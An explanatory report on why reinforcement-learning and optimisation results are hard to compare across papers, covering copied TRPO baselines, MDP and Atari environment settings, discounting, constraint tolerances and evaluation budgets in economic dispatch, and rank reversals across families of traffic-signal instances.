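# Why reinforcement-learning and optimisation results are hard to compare across papers, and what rerunning the baselines shows

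## What a comparison between two methods claims

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving rewards. Optimisation is the wider study of finding the best solution to a problem, or at least a good one, when a number measures how good each solution is. Proofs settle some questions in both fields, but most new methods are accepted because of experimental results. A researcher runs the new method on some test problems, compares its scores with those of existing methods, called baselines, and concludes that the new method is better. Some researchers run the baselines themselves. Others use copied numbers, which are baseline scores taken from earlier papers.

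Copying a baseline's score makes sense only if the baseline has a single score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) examined published scores for trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a 2015 algorithm that had become a standard baseline for controlling simulated robots. They used two tasks, Hopper, a one-legged robot, and HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner, which both reward the robot mainly for moving forward fast. Some of the scores came from *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016), which introduced a code library called rllab. Others came from runs of the original TRPO code and from two papers by Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues that proposed rivals to TRPO, *Q-Prop* (2016) and *Interpolated Policy Gradient* (2017). Henderson and colleagues added their own results from rllab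 and a second library, OpenAI Baselines.

| Source of the TRPO score | Hopper, average | Hopper, best average | HalfCheetah, average | HalfCheetah, best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | 1,183 | – | 1,914 | – |
| *Q-Prop* | – | 2,486 | – | 4,734 |
| *Interpolated Policy Gradient* | – | – | – | 2,889 |
| Original TRPO code | – | 3,669 | – | 4,855 |
| Henderson and colleagues, rllab code | 2,021 | 3,229 | 3,576 | 5,197 |
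| Henderson and colleagues, Baselines code | 2,965 | 3,034 | 1,046 | 1,046 |

On HalfCheetah the published best averages run from 2,889 to 4,855. A new method scoring 4,000 in 2017 would have beaten TRPO or lost to it depending on which paper its inventor copied from. The two reruns disagree in a more awkward way. By average return, the Baselines code did better than rllab on Hopper, by about 940 points, and worse on HalfCheetah, by about 2,500. (The reversal holds for the average only. By best average, rllab led on both tasks.)

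### The terms

An agent is the program that chooses actions, and the environment is whatever responds to them. In Hopper, the environment is a physics simulator. At each step the agent observes the environment's state, picks an action by following its policy (a rule that gives each action a probability in each state), and receives a reward, a single number. An episode is one attempt from start to finish. The return, listed in the table above, is the sum of the rewards over an episode.

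Duan and colleagues write each task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a list of seven items:

(S, A, P, r, ρ₀, γ, T)

S is the set of possible states and A the set of actions. P gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action; "Markov" means that nothing earlier matters. The reward function is r, and ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states. The discount factor γ, at most 1, shrinks rewards that come later, and T is the horizon, the greatest length of an episode. The agent looks for a policy π with a high expected discounted return:

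η(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Changing any of the seven creates a different problem, even if the robot and the task's name stay the same. The horizon is one example. Duan and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99 on episodes of up to 500 steps but reported undiscounted returns, while the HalfCheetah episodes in *Q-Prop* and *Interpolated Policy Gradient* lasted 1,000 steps. If a robot receives a reward of 1 per step, its discounted return is about 99.3 over 500 steps and 100.0 over 1,000. The longer episode therefore hardly changes what the agent trains for, but it doubles the undiscounted score from 500 to 1,000.

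An optimisation problem has an objective and usually some constraints: minimise f(x), subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for each i. In the travelling salesman problem x is a tour, f is its length, and the constraints make the tour visit every city once. A heuristic is a procedure that looks for good solutions without any guarantee of finding the best one. Reinforcement learning fits the same mould, with the policy as x and the expected return as an objective to maximise. TRPO, for its part, works by solving a small constrained problem over and over. Having gathered experience with its current policy πₖ, it looks for a new policy π that will

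maximise E[ (π(a|s) / πₖ(a|s)) · A(s, a) ], subject to E[ D(πₖ ‖ π) ] ≤ δ

Here A(s, a), the advantage, estimates how much more return action a brings in state s than the policy's usual behaviour would. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The update shifts probability towards actions that turned out well, and δ limits how far it shifts.

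The cap δ is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone chooses before the run and the method does not learn. Duan and colleagues searched values of δ between 0.001 and 5, and settled on 0.001 for balancing a double pendulum and 0.08 for a four-legged robot. The name "TRPO" alone therefore does not identify one procedure. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) call an algorithm with every hyperparameter set a "fully-specified algorithm". They liken it to a subspecies of laboratory rat, and the agents it produces to individual rats. These agents have a good deal in common but behave differently, because their neural networks start from random weights and because each agent's experience depends on its own choices and on chance events in the environment. The seed is the number that starts the program's random number generator, so different seeds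 give different runs of the same method.

### Six things behind one score

With these terms one can write down what a reported score depends on:

score = F(problem, algorithm, code, tuning, measurement, chance)

"Problem" means the full problem formulation, which is the seven items of the MDP in reinforcement learning and the objective and constraints in optimisation. "Code" is the particular program that implements the algorithm. "Tuning" covers how the researcher chose the hyperparameters, and also the tuning budget, which is the number of trials or amount of computation used to choose them. "Measurement" is the evaluation protocol, the rules for how many runs to make, when to score them and how to average the scores. "Chance" is the effect of the random seeds.

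The TRPO scores differ in nearly all of these. Duan and colleagues used rllab's own versions of the tasks and averaged the return over the whole of training, including the early period when the robot can barely move. *Q-Prop* reports the highest average return that TRPO reached at any point in 30,000 episodes, with the best of three batch sizes (the amount of experience used in each update). *Interpolated Policy Gradient* reports the highest average return within 10,000 episodes, at one fixed batch size, over three seeds.

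Henderson and colleagues list 500 training iterations for every score, but the amount of experience in an iteration varied. Duan and colleagues simulated 50,000 steps per iteration, or 25 million in all. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), an earlier study by Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Henderson paper, first reported the rllab reruns. It gives about 12,500 episodes for 500 iterations, or 12.5 million steps on HalfCheetah. At 5,000 steps per iteration, the default that Henderson and colleagues list for TRPO, 500 iterations come to 2.5 million steps. One of the scores listed at 500 iterations, 5,197, also looks like a mistake, because Islam and colleagues report that figure after 5,000 iterations and 3,981 after 500.

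The reversal between the two libraries may not come from the code alone. Henderson and colleagues present the reruns as a comparison of code under the same hyperparameters, but Islam and colleagues say the rllab figures were obtained with the best settings they could find. If so, the HalfCheetah result compares a tuned rllab run with a Baselines run that had roughly a fifth of the training and probably less tuning. Implementations of the same algorithm do differ in ways that change its score, but we can't tell by how much from these two rows.

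A reader cannot make TRPO scores copied from different sources comparable by adding a constant. Converting the rllab averages into the Baselines averages would take a positive correction on one problem and a negative one on the other. Whatever mixture of code, tuning and training length causes the gap, its effect depends on the problem.

Now take the sentence "method A beats method B". It is about the algorithm alone. Write p, c, h, m and ω for the problem, code, tuning, measurement and chance. What the reader takes away is

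F(A; p, c, h, m, ω) > F(B; p, c, h, m, ω)

and what a comparison with a copied number delivers is

F(A; p, c, h, m, ω) > F(B; p′, c′, h′, m′, ω′)

The second inequality does not imply the first. To infer the first, somebody has to show that the five remaining parts were equal or differed too little to change the ranking. Running all the methods in a shared setting (one environment, one reward function, one evaluation protocol) controls for p and m, but on its own it does not control for code, tuning or chance.

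Two algorithms cannot have identical code, and their hyperparameters may not even correspond, but a researcher can give them the same underlying library, tuning budget and number of seeds. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022) ask for much the same in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, a review of 41 design choices that can lead to a false conclusion. They say a fair comparison gives every model the same resources for tuning and computation and does not handicap the baselines. They also want the competing models to learn from the same experience. That is usually impossible in reinforcement learning because, as Patterson and colleagues point out, the agent generates its own training data. The closest alternative is to use the same environment and the same number of steps.

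Using the same setting for every method can still favour one of them. *Q-Prop* used the best batch size for each method, and its new method, also called Q-Prop, had a best average of 4,811 on HalfCheetah against TRPO's 4,734, a lead of under 2 per cent. In *Interpolated Policy Gradient*, a later paper with the same lead author, Q-Prop scored 4,178 and TRPO 2,889 on the same task, a lead of 45 per cent. That paper gave every method a batch size of 5,000 steps, although *Q-Prop* had already noted that TRPO typically needs about 25,000 to perform well. It also counted only the first 10,000 episodes, which favours methods that learn faster, and fast learning was the main advantage claimed for Q-Prop. Q-Prop led TRPO in both papers, but the size of the lead depends on the amount of training and the tuning, so the results can differ this much without an error in either paper.

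### Repeating, reproducing and generalising

There are several ways to check a published result, and people often confuse them. In this report, repeating a result means running the authors' own code again on the same problem with the same settings. Reproducing it means getting the result again on the same problem from new code. A reimplementation is new code for a published method, written from its description. Generalising a result means finding that it also holds on other problems.

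Of the six parts, repeating an experiment varies only chance, or nothing at all if the seeds stay the same. Reproducing it changes the code as well. Generalising changes the problem, and often the tuning too, since good settings for one problem can be poor for the next. The checks can therefore fail for different reasons. A finding that fails to generalise may still be correct for the problem on which it was tested. If a reimplementation gives a different score, the fault may lie in the original code, the new code, or a description too thin to build from. In *Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation*, López-Ibáñez, Branke and Paquete (2021) suggest working backwards when a result does not carry over to new problems, first returning to the original problems and then, if that fails too, to the original code, with the original seeds if possible.

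Researchers disagree about the value of rerunning a paper's original code. Some hold that it adds no evidence for the paper's claims, and a rerun does repeat any bugs in the program. The statistician David Donoho and his colleagues argued the other side in 2009. In a passage quoted in Barba (2018), *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, they said that when two independent implementations disagree, nobody can find out why unless both teams have shared their code and data. The two views are compatible, since agreement from new code is the stronger confirmation, but disagreement is hard to interpret without the old code. The same reasoning supports the calibration run, in which a researcher who has recreated someone else's problem first runs a published baseline on it and checks that it gives the published score.

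Researchers use "reproduce" and "replicate" inconsistently. Barba sorted publications from many fields by how they use the two words. Some make no distinction. Others use "reproduce" for getting the same results from the same data and code, and "replicate" for reaching the same findings in a new study. A third group reverses these definitions. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, has used both sets of definitions. In 2020, *New Changes to Badging Terminology* announced that ACM would swap its definitions of the two terms.

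| Word in this text | Code | Problem | ACM's word before the change | ACM's word since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The authors' own | Same | Replicate | Reproduce |
| Reproduce | New | Same | Reproduce | Replicate |
| Generalise | Either | Different | None | None |

(ACM says "repeat" only when the original team reruns its own experiment. Here the word applies whoever does the running.)

The rllab rerun of TRPO on HalfCheetah used Duan and colleagues' library, but it is not a repeat of their result under these definitions. The task version, settings, amount of training and averaging method had all changed, so the gap between 1,914 and 3,576 is not evidence that either figure is wrong.

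## What a problem description leaves open

A name, and even a page of description, can fit several different problems. Yet readers usually check that two papers' scores come from the same problem by comparing names, such as HalfCheetah or the Atari game Breakout.

Let D be a description and M(D) the set of all fully specified problems that fit it. D is underspecified if M(D) contains problems on which the methods under comparison may rank differently. With code, tuning, measurement and chance held equal, evidence warrants the claim "A beats B on D" only if it shows that

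F(A; p) > F(B; p) for every p in M(D)

An experiment that runs both methods in a shared setting compares them on one member of M(D) and supports a claim about that member. If one method's result is copied from another paper, the comparison may not support even that claim, because the two methods may have run on different members.

Not every omission does harm. Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking in Optimization*, separate "the" sphere function, a standard test for optimisation methods, from a concrete instance such as

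f(x) = α(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² + x₅²) + β

with fixed values of α and β. Suppose a paper mentions only "the sphere function in five dimensions". Gradient descent, which moves downhill in proportion to the slope, multiplies each coordinate by 1 − 2ηα at every step, where η is its step size. With η = 0.1 and α = 1 the factor is 0.8, and the method closes in on the minimum at zero. With α = 20 the factor is −3, and it flies off. A method that uses only comparisons (which of two points is lower?) follows the same path in both cases, so the ranking of the two methods can depend on α. The constant β shifts the reported values but changes neither method's path. For these two methods, leaving out α makes the description underspecified. Leaving out β does not, although a score copied from a run with another β would still mislead.

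Randomness within a problem does not make its description incomplete. A card game with a shuffled pack is one problem, because the rules fix the distribution of shuffles. An MDP with random starting states is likewise fully specified once their distribution, ρ₀, is given. Running more seeds gives a better estimate of a method's average score on that MDP, but not of its score under a different ρ₀. Vagueness about the algorithm is a separate issue, since a paper can describe its environment completely and still omit the learning rate.

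### Atari, element by element

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2013, connects a learning program to an emulator of the Atari 2600 games console. It became a standard benchmark after 2015, when Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues used it to train the deep Q-network (DQN). DQN is a neural network that predicts the discounted return that will follow each action. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest prediction and sometimes a random one.

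Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, works out which MDP an Atari game is. The ALE and the libraries that researchers put on top of it add options, most of which change some element of the MDP one would naturally assume, in which the screen images are the states, the joystick positions are the actions and the emulator supplies the dynamics.

| Element | Option | Usual or default setting |
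|---|---|---|
| States | Frames for which each action repeats (frame skip) | 4 |
| States | Images the agent sees together (frame stack) | 4 |
| Actions | Joystick events on offer | A reduced set for each game |
| Starting states | Idle actions before play | A random number from 0 to 30 |
| Reward | Clipping | To the range −1 to 1 |
| Dynamics | Chance that the previous action repeats | 0.25 |
| Dynamics | Loss of a life ends the episode | Off in Dopamine and Gymnasium, on in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 |
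| Horizon | Longest episode | 108,000 frames |

A single image of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving, so the next image depends on more than the current one, which violates the Markov property. Stacking the last four images restores some of the missing information, and the frame skip determines how far apart in time those images are. Castro therefore argues that the ALE is a partially observable MDP, in which the agent must infer the state from its observations.

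The joystick has nine positions, each with or without the fire button, which makes 18 actions. In the game Phoenix, up-left, left and down-left all do the same thing, and the ALE's reduced set has 8 actions. An agent that explores at random will behave differently with the full set of 18 than with the reduced set, because some moves have more duplicates than others in the full set.

The random idle actions and the repeated ("sticky") actions are there because the console is deterministic. Without them, an agent could score well by memorising one long sequence of button presses.

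Ending the episode when the player loses a life has a less obvious effect. DQN learns by moving its prediction for each action towards a target:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), or just r if the episode ends at s′

Here Q is the network's prediction and s′ is the next state. Suppose the player loses a life on a move that earns no reward, and the agent expects a discounted return of 50 from the rest of the game. The target for that move is 0.99 × 50 = 49.5 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. Ending the episode therefore makes losing a life as bad as losing the game, when it would otherwise do little harm.

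Castro tested several of these options by training DQN in the Dopamine library, with five seeds per setting and 95 per cent confidence intervals. He describes the effect of frame skipping and stacking as "big", and says the action set and the life-loss rule can have a "large" effect. He reports the results as learning curves, without numerical effect sizes. They are good evidence against copying an Atari score from a paper that used other options, but weaker evidence that the options reverse rankings, because he used only one algorithm in these tests.

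Convention narrows the set of problems that "Breakout" can refer to, but conventions change. The ALE's creators originally skipped five frames, and Mnih and colleagues changed this to four. Two conventions for handling the loss of a life are also in use at the same time, so a paper that names the game and the algorithm but not the library fits at least two problems.

Reward clipping can be part of the problem or part of the algorithm, depending on how the agent is scored. Points vary enormously between Atari games, and clipping let Mnih and colleagues use the same hyperparameters for all of them. But it also means the agent can't tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, so ten prizes of 1 point count for ten times as much in training as a single prize of 1,000. Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards only in training and scored the agent by the game's own points. Used this way, clipping is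 part of the algorithm, and a method without it can compete on the same problem. If the clipped reward is also the score, clipping is part of the problem, and methods with and without it are solving different problems.

### Two discount factors

The discount factor, γ, is also sometimes treated as part of the problem and sometimes as part of the agent. Duan and colleagues list it among the seven items of the MDP, while Castro leaves it out of his definition and treats it as belonging to the agent. For tasks that have no discounting of their own, Patterson and colleagues similarly treat γ as a hyperparameter of any algorithm that discounts, and say the researcher should report the undiscounted return.

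An agent can be perfect at what it was trained for and still score badly. For example, it might have to choose between 10 points after 10 steps and 20 points after 100 steps.

| | 10 points after 10 steps | 20 points after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Value with γ = 0.99 | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| Value with γ = 0.999 | 9.9 | 18.1 |
| Undiscounted score | 10 | 20 |

An agent that trains with γ = 0.99 should take the 10 points, and an agent with γ = 0.999 should wait for the 20. The score then favours the second agent, regardless of which one has the better learning rule. Researchers still choose values of γ well below 1 because distant rewards make the return noisy and hard to predict, so a shortsighted agent often learns faster.

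Undiscounted scoring is not always right either. Patterson and colleagues use a maze that pays 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. Every successful episode has an undiscounted return of 1, whether the agent took 15 steps or 9,000. With a discount of 0.99, the return is about 0.86 for 15 steps and 0.13 for 200. Only discounting gives faster episodes a higher return here, so the discount has to be part of the problem.

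Castro recommends that papers report both γ_train and γ_eval. Methods may use different values of γ_train, and some train with several at once, but γ_eval must be the same for all of them. For Atari, γ_eval is normally 1.

### When runs and episodes stop

The DQN experiments lasted 200 million frames per game, or 50 million agent steps at four frames per step. At 60 frames a second, that is about 38 days of play. (Castro gives 38 hours, which must be a mistake.) In 2020 Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced the "100k" benchmark, which stops after 100,000 agent steps, just under two hours of play. Runs in other papers have stopped at 4, 40 or 100 million frames. The longest of these runs is 500 times the shortest, though a reader who mistakes the 100,000 steps for frames will get 2,000.

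Short runs favour methods that learn quickly, so the winner can depend on when the experiment stops. Castro cites a 2024 study he wrote with Johan Obando Ceron and others, which found that rankings are highly sensitive to run length. The right length depends on the question. Two hours of play is suitable for testing how well a method learns from little data, while 38 days is suitable for testing what it can eventually reach. If a description omits the length, readers can't tell which of the two the score measures.

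Even when two papers train agents for the same number of episodes, the comparison can mislead because episodes vary in length. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, one agent spends 9,999 steps of its first episode exploring a maze thoroughly, while another finds the goal by chance after 100 steps. In the second episode, the first agent takes a nearly perfect route and seems to have learned far faster, but it may have no advantage when learning is measured in steps.

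A walking robot's episode can end because the robot falls, after which it can earn no more reward, or because a time limit interrupts it while it is walking well and would have earned more. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step for staying upright, with γ = 0.99. If it would never fall, its expected discounted return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. At the final step before the limit, a DQN-style target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 if the program treats the limit as an interruption, but 1 if it treats the limit as a fall. The robot's posture may be the same as it was in the middle of the episode, so treating the limit as a fall trains the network towards conflicting values for the same state.

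Treating the limit as a real ending is legitimate if the task is to collect as much reward as possible in, say, 1,000 steps. The agent then needs to know how many steps remain, since the best action may depend on it. The phrase "episodes last up to 1,000 steps" fits both this task and one in which the limit isn't a real ending, and the best policy for one may be poor for the other.

### Tolerances, repairs and budgets in optimisation

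An optimisation problem has fewer parts than an MDP, and one might expect less room for trouble. Economic dispatch suggests otherwise. The task is to divide a demand for electricity among generators as cheaply as possible. If generator j produces power Pⱼ, the simplest version is

minimise Σ (aⱼ + bⱼPⱼ + cⱼPⱼ²), subject to Σ Pⱼ = demand + transmission losses

with upper and lower limits on each Pⱼ. Visutarrom and Chiang (2024), in *Economic dispatch using metaheuristics*, reviewed about 150 papers on the problem and collected 13 test cases. Several turned out to exist in more than one version, with slightly different coefficients and different optimal costs, and counting the versions separately gave 22.

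Their own results show what would happen if someone confused two versions of the 40-generator case, which differ only in the cost coefficients of two generators. They proposed L-HMDE, an algorithm that shrinks its population of candidate solutions during the run, and compared it with HMDE, the same algorithm with a constant population.

| Average cost, dollars per hour | First version | Second version |
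|---|---|---|
| L-HMDE | 121,417.94 | 121,375.89 |
| HMDE | 121,420.13 | 121,376.08 |

L-HMDE has the lower average on both versions, by about 2 dollars on the first and 19 cents on the second. Comparing HMDE on the second version with L-HMDE on the first would make HMDE look better by 42 dollars.

The problem description also leaves open how closely a solution must meet the constraint. Computers rarely satisfy an equation exactly, so researchers accept any solution whose supply is within some tolerance ε of what the system needs. In a six-generator case, L-HMDE reached a cost of 15,449.90 with an error of about 0.000000003 megawatts. Two rival methods had published lower costs, 15,449.61 and 15,449.80, but with errors of 0.087 and 0.0029 megawatts. When Visutarrom and Chiang loosened their own tolerance to 0.08, L-HMDE found a solution costing 15,449.62. They have an interest in explaining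 why L-HMDE's cost was higher, but the rerun supports their explanation that most of the difference from the cheapest solution came from the tolerance.

Methods also differ in how they handle candidates that break a constraint. Some add a penalty to the objective. To minimise x subject to x ≥ 1, for instance, a method might minimise x + λ(1 − x)² wherever x is below 1. The minimum is then at x = 1 − 1/(2λ), which is 0.95 for λ = 10. The true optimum is 1, so a paper that accepts 0.95 as a solution will report a lower score than any method that satisfies the constraint can reach.

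Other methods repair the candidate instead, and the choice of repair can matter more than the rest of the algorithm. Visutarrom and Chiang changed only the repair procedure in L-HMDE on a case with 140 generators. The average cost was 1,657,963 with their own procedure and 1,753,593, or 5.8 per cent more, with one that spreads the error equally over all generators. Constraint handling of this kind is part of the algorithm, but the tolerance is part of the problem and needs to be the same for all methods.

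A problem description can also leave the evaluation budget open. Suppose two methods each run for 1,000 iterations and evaluate the objective once per population member per iteration. With a population of 50, the first uses 50,000 evaluations, while the second, with a population of 20, uses 20,000.

| | Population 50 | Population 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations in 1,000 iterations | 50,000 | 20,000 |
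| Iterations allowed by 20,000 evaluations | 400 | 1,000 |
| Iterations allowed by 50,000 evaluations | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Comparing the two methods at 1,000 iterations each is unfair because the first evaluates two and a half times as many candidate solutions. Multiplying population size by iterations may also give the wrong count. Teaching–learning-based optimisation, a popular method from the early 2010s, makes two new candidates per member in each iteration, so with a population of 50 it would use at least 100,000 evaluations over 1,000 iterations, not 50,000.

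Researchers have long argued over counts like these. Crepinsek, Liu and Mernik (2014), in *Replication and comparison of computational experiments in applied evolutionary computing*, gave examples of faulty comparisons in economic dispatch and complained that many papers describe their settings in too little detail for anyone to repeat the experiments. *Is a comparison of results meaningful from the inexact replications of computational experiments?* (2016) came out of a dispute over teaching–learning-based optimisation. It estimates the error that miscounted evaluations can cause and advises researchers to avoid inexact replications or state a margin of error.

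Ravber, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum number of generations as a stopping criterion considered harmful*, compared seven evolutionary algorithms (methods that improve a population over successive generations) under four kinds of stopping rule. They found that the rule could change the rankings by statistically significant amounts. In one case an algorithm used 50 times more evaluations in a single generation. They conclude that this puts most published work in question. That conclusion is too broad to rest on one extreme case, because the damage to any given paper depends on which algorithms it compared and whether it stopped them by generations.

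Limiting runs by iterations is hard to avoid, though, because some software offers no other way to stop them. For *Performance Comparison of Single-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms Implemented in Different Frameworks* (2025), Ravber, Šmid and colleagues examined 13 code libraries and found five that could stop a run only after a set number of generations or iterations. They had to add their own counters for calls to the objective function. In one library, the counter revealed redundant calls that an iteration limit would have hidden.

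Evaluations are a better unit than iterations, but an evaluation count still doesn't fully describe a run. L-HMDE may make up to 30 attempts to repair a candidate, and its budget counts the whole sequence as one evaluation. Its population also shrinks from 15 to 4 on a schedule tied to the total budget, so after 25,000 evaluations it has about 10 members if the budget is 50,000 and 4 if the budget is 25,000. A reader therefore can't take the score for a 25,000-evaluation run from the halfway point of a 50,000-evaluation run, even if the paper prints the whole curve.

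### Can any description be complete?

An obvious objection is that no description can meet this standard, because there is always another detail to specify. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, an experiment tests one implementation, with its programming language, compiler and library versions. If every description is underspecified, the criticism seems to apply equally to all papers.

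The problem description D doesn't have to fix everything. The definition requires only that the problems left in M(D) agree on the ranking. An author can therefore leave some things out without harm, such as the sphere function's β, but it is difficult to know which.

Released code avoids much of this difficulty, because a program needs a definite frame skip to run. Code can also reveal where a paper's description is wrong or incomplete. When Ravber and colleagues read the released program for the artificial bee colony algorithm, they found a different selection formula from the one in its inventors' paper, and a step that the paper never mentions. Descriptions of environments can go wrong in the same way, since environments are programs too. Papers still need to give the code's version number, because a later release may change a default.

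Code does not show which settings matter. The rule about losing a life and the size of the screen image are each a single line in a list of options. This is not a problem for someone rerunning the program, which already includes every setting. But someone rebuilding the problem in another simulator has to decide which settings to carry over, and can find out which ones matter only by changing them one at a time and running at least two methods.

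## One problem instance or many

Released code specifies the problem its authors solved, but that may be only one of thousands they hope their method can solve. "Control a traffic light" covers every junction with signals, and junctions differ in their lanes, turnings, speed limits and traffic. Each junction is a separate MDP, or instance, and together they form a family. Unlike the gap left when an author forgets to mention the frame skip, this breadth is intended, because people want a signal controller that works at more than one junction.

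Researchers nonetheless tend to test on very few instances. *LibSignal* (Mei, Lei and colleagues, 2022) lists 21 learned signal controllers and the data used for each. Nine used a single road network or data set, and none used more than four, although a network can contain many junctions. One of them covers 81 in Manhattan. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (November 2026) still uses only two test sites, a grid and a network from the German city of Ingolstadt.

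### Averaging over a family

Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define a method's overall performance on a task as

E = Σᵢ sᵢ pᵢ

Here sᵢ is the method's normalised score on instance i, and pᵢ is the instance's importance weight. The weights sum to 1. For traffic, s can be the average delay per vehicle divided by the delay under a standard controller, so lower is better and 1 means no improvement. The following example uses three invented junctions.

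| | Junction 1 | Junction 2 | Junction 3 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | |
| Method A | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Method B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

A researcher who tested only at junction 1 would report that A beats B by 0.20. Over all three junctions, B beats A by 0.15, and A is slightly worse than the standard controller.

The result depends on the weights. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, A would win by 0.78 to 0.90. It also depends on the normalisation, which is easier to miss. Suppose the standard controller's delay is 60 seconds at junction 1, 10 at junction 2 and 20 at junction 3. With the original weights, the average delay is 20.4 seconds under A and 20.75 under B, so A wins instead of B. Dividing by the standard delay makes a 10 per cent saving at a quiet junction count as much as a 10 per cent saving at a jammed one. Both choices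 are part of the problem formulation, and authors need to state them.

Jayawardana and colleagues train a new policy at every junction, so their sum measures how well a learning method performs across the family. Training a single policy and using it at all the junctions would be a different test, and a method can do well on one and poorly on the other.

### The Salt Lake City study

For their main experiment, Jayawardana and colleagues took six signal controllers from RESCO, a 2021 benchmark. Four of them learn. IDQN trains a deep Q-network at each junction, while IPPO trains a controller at each junction with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a successor to TRPO. MPLight uses "pressure", roughly the difference between the queues before and after the junction, and MPLight* adds more sensor data. The other two do not learn. One is a fixed-time controller with tuned timings, and the other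 is max pressure, which gives the green light to the traffic with the highest pressure.

The instances came from maps and traffic counts for Salt Lake City. Six features described each junction: the number of lanes, their length, the speed limit, the traffic inflow, and the numbers of left-turn and right-turn lanes. This gave 164 distinct junctions, weighted by how often each kind occurs. An appendix mentions 345, perhaps the count before identical junctions were merged. The standard controller used fixed timings that had not been tuned.

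IPPO's "reported" score of 0.84 made it look like one of the better methods. Over the family of problem instances it scored about 1.7, the worst of the six methods, with about 70 per cent more delay than the untuned timer. The tuned timer and max pressure both beat all four learned controllers.

Jayawardana and colleagues obtained the reported scores by rerunning the methods at one junction in Ingolstadt, so a difference in code doesn't explain the change from 0.84 to 1.7. But that junction isn't in the Salt Lake City family, so the change reflects a move from one city to another as well as from one junction to many. Part of the gap may also come from tuning, because finding good settings for every junction is easier with a timer than with a learned controller.

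The paper also reports a mean inflow of 73.5 vehicles per hour with a standard deviation of 774. If those figures describe 345 junctions, a single junction must carry about a third of all the traffic, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. Jayawardana and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence against reinforcement learning for traffic signals. The study is much stronger evidence that results from one junction are a poor guide to results across a city.

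Mei and colleagues published their own comparison later in 2022. They ran ten controllers on several networks, using the same traffic simulator as RESCO and a second one. These are some of the average travel times, in seconds, from the first simulator.

| Network | Max pressure | IDQN | PressLight | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityFlow, one junction | 137.9 | 91.7 | 97.6 | 182.8 |
| Cologne, one junction | 56.9 | 50.0 | 54.5 | 1,134.2 |
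| Cologne, three junctions | 59.6 | 60.2 | 77.1 | 70.1 |
| Grid of 16 junctions | 143.8 | 143.3 | 147.2 | 206.3 |

PressLight is another learned controller that uses pressure. IPPO loses to max pressure on all four networks, consistent with the Salt Lake City result, though Mei and colleagues stopped training after 200 rounds and note that methods like IPPO learn slowly. IDQN does better here than in Salt Lake City. Mei and colleagues conclude that IDQN and similar methods beat the controllers without learning "all the time", but their own figures contradict this, since max pressure beats every learned controller in the table on the Cologne network with three junctions.

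Two more recent studies favour learning, but each tested only a single junction. In *LightSim* (2026), DQN beats fixed-time and max-pressure control at every level of demand tested. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports 11 to 31 per cent less delay than an optimised controller that responds to detected vehicles. In that study, a policy trained on one pattern of journeys did worse when the pattern changed substantially, while a policy trained on several patterns kept its advantage. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) lists unfamiliar demand and unfamiliar road networks among the key remaining challenges. None of these studies reruns the six controllers across a city, so they can't confirm or overturn the 2022 ranking.

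Some of the same researchers have since built a much larger family of problem instances. *IntersectionZoo* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024) models 16,334 junctions in ten US cities, with about a million traffic scenarios. The task is to drive cars through junctions with low emissions, not to control the signals, and one policy has to work across many scenarios. Popular multi-agent methods did poorly on it.

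### Pendulums, hoppers and Atari games

Rankings also change on the small simulated tasks that most algorithm papers use. Jayawardana and colleagues made five versions each of a pendulum swing-up task, a quadcopter obstacle course and a task with a three-part swimming robot. They trained PPO, TRPO and TD3 separately on every version. PPO and TRPO did equally well on one quadcopter course, but PPO led by about 0.75 on another, on a scale where 1 means finishing the course. PPO also got stuck on two of the five courses and on one version each of the pendulum and swimmer tasks, although all the versions were solvable.

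They then built larger families by combining values of gravity, mass, length and so on. On the standard cartpole task, balancing a pole on a cart, four algorithms had perfect scores. Across 576 variants, PPO came first but solved only 61 per cent optimally. Across 180 pendulum variants, soft actor-critic (SAC) replaced TRPO in first place. Across 120 variants of HalfCheetah, only third and fourth place changed. This evidence is weaker than the traffic study because these families weren't drawn from a real application. Some cartpole variants have about a hundredth of the Earth's gravity, and a method's failure there may not matter to anyone, yet every variant counts equally.

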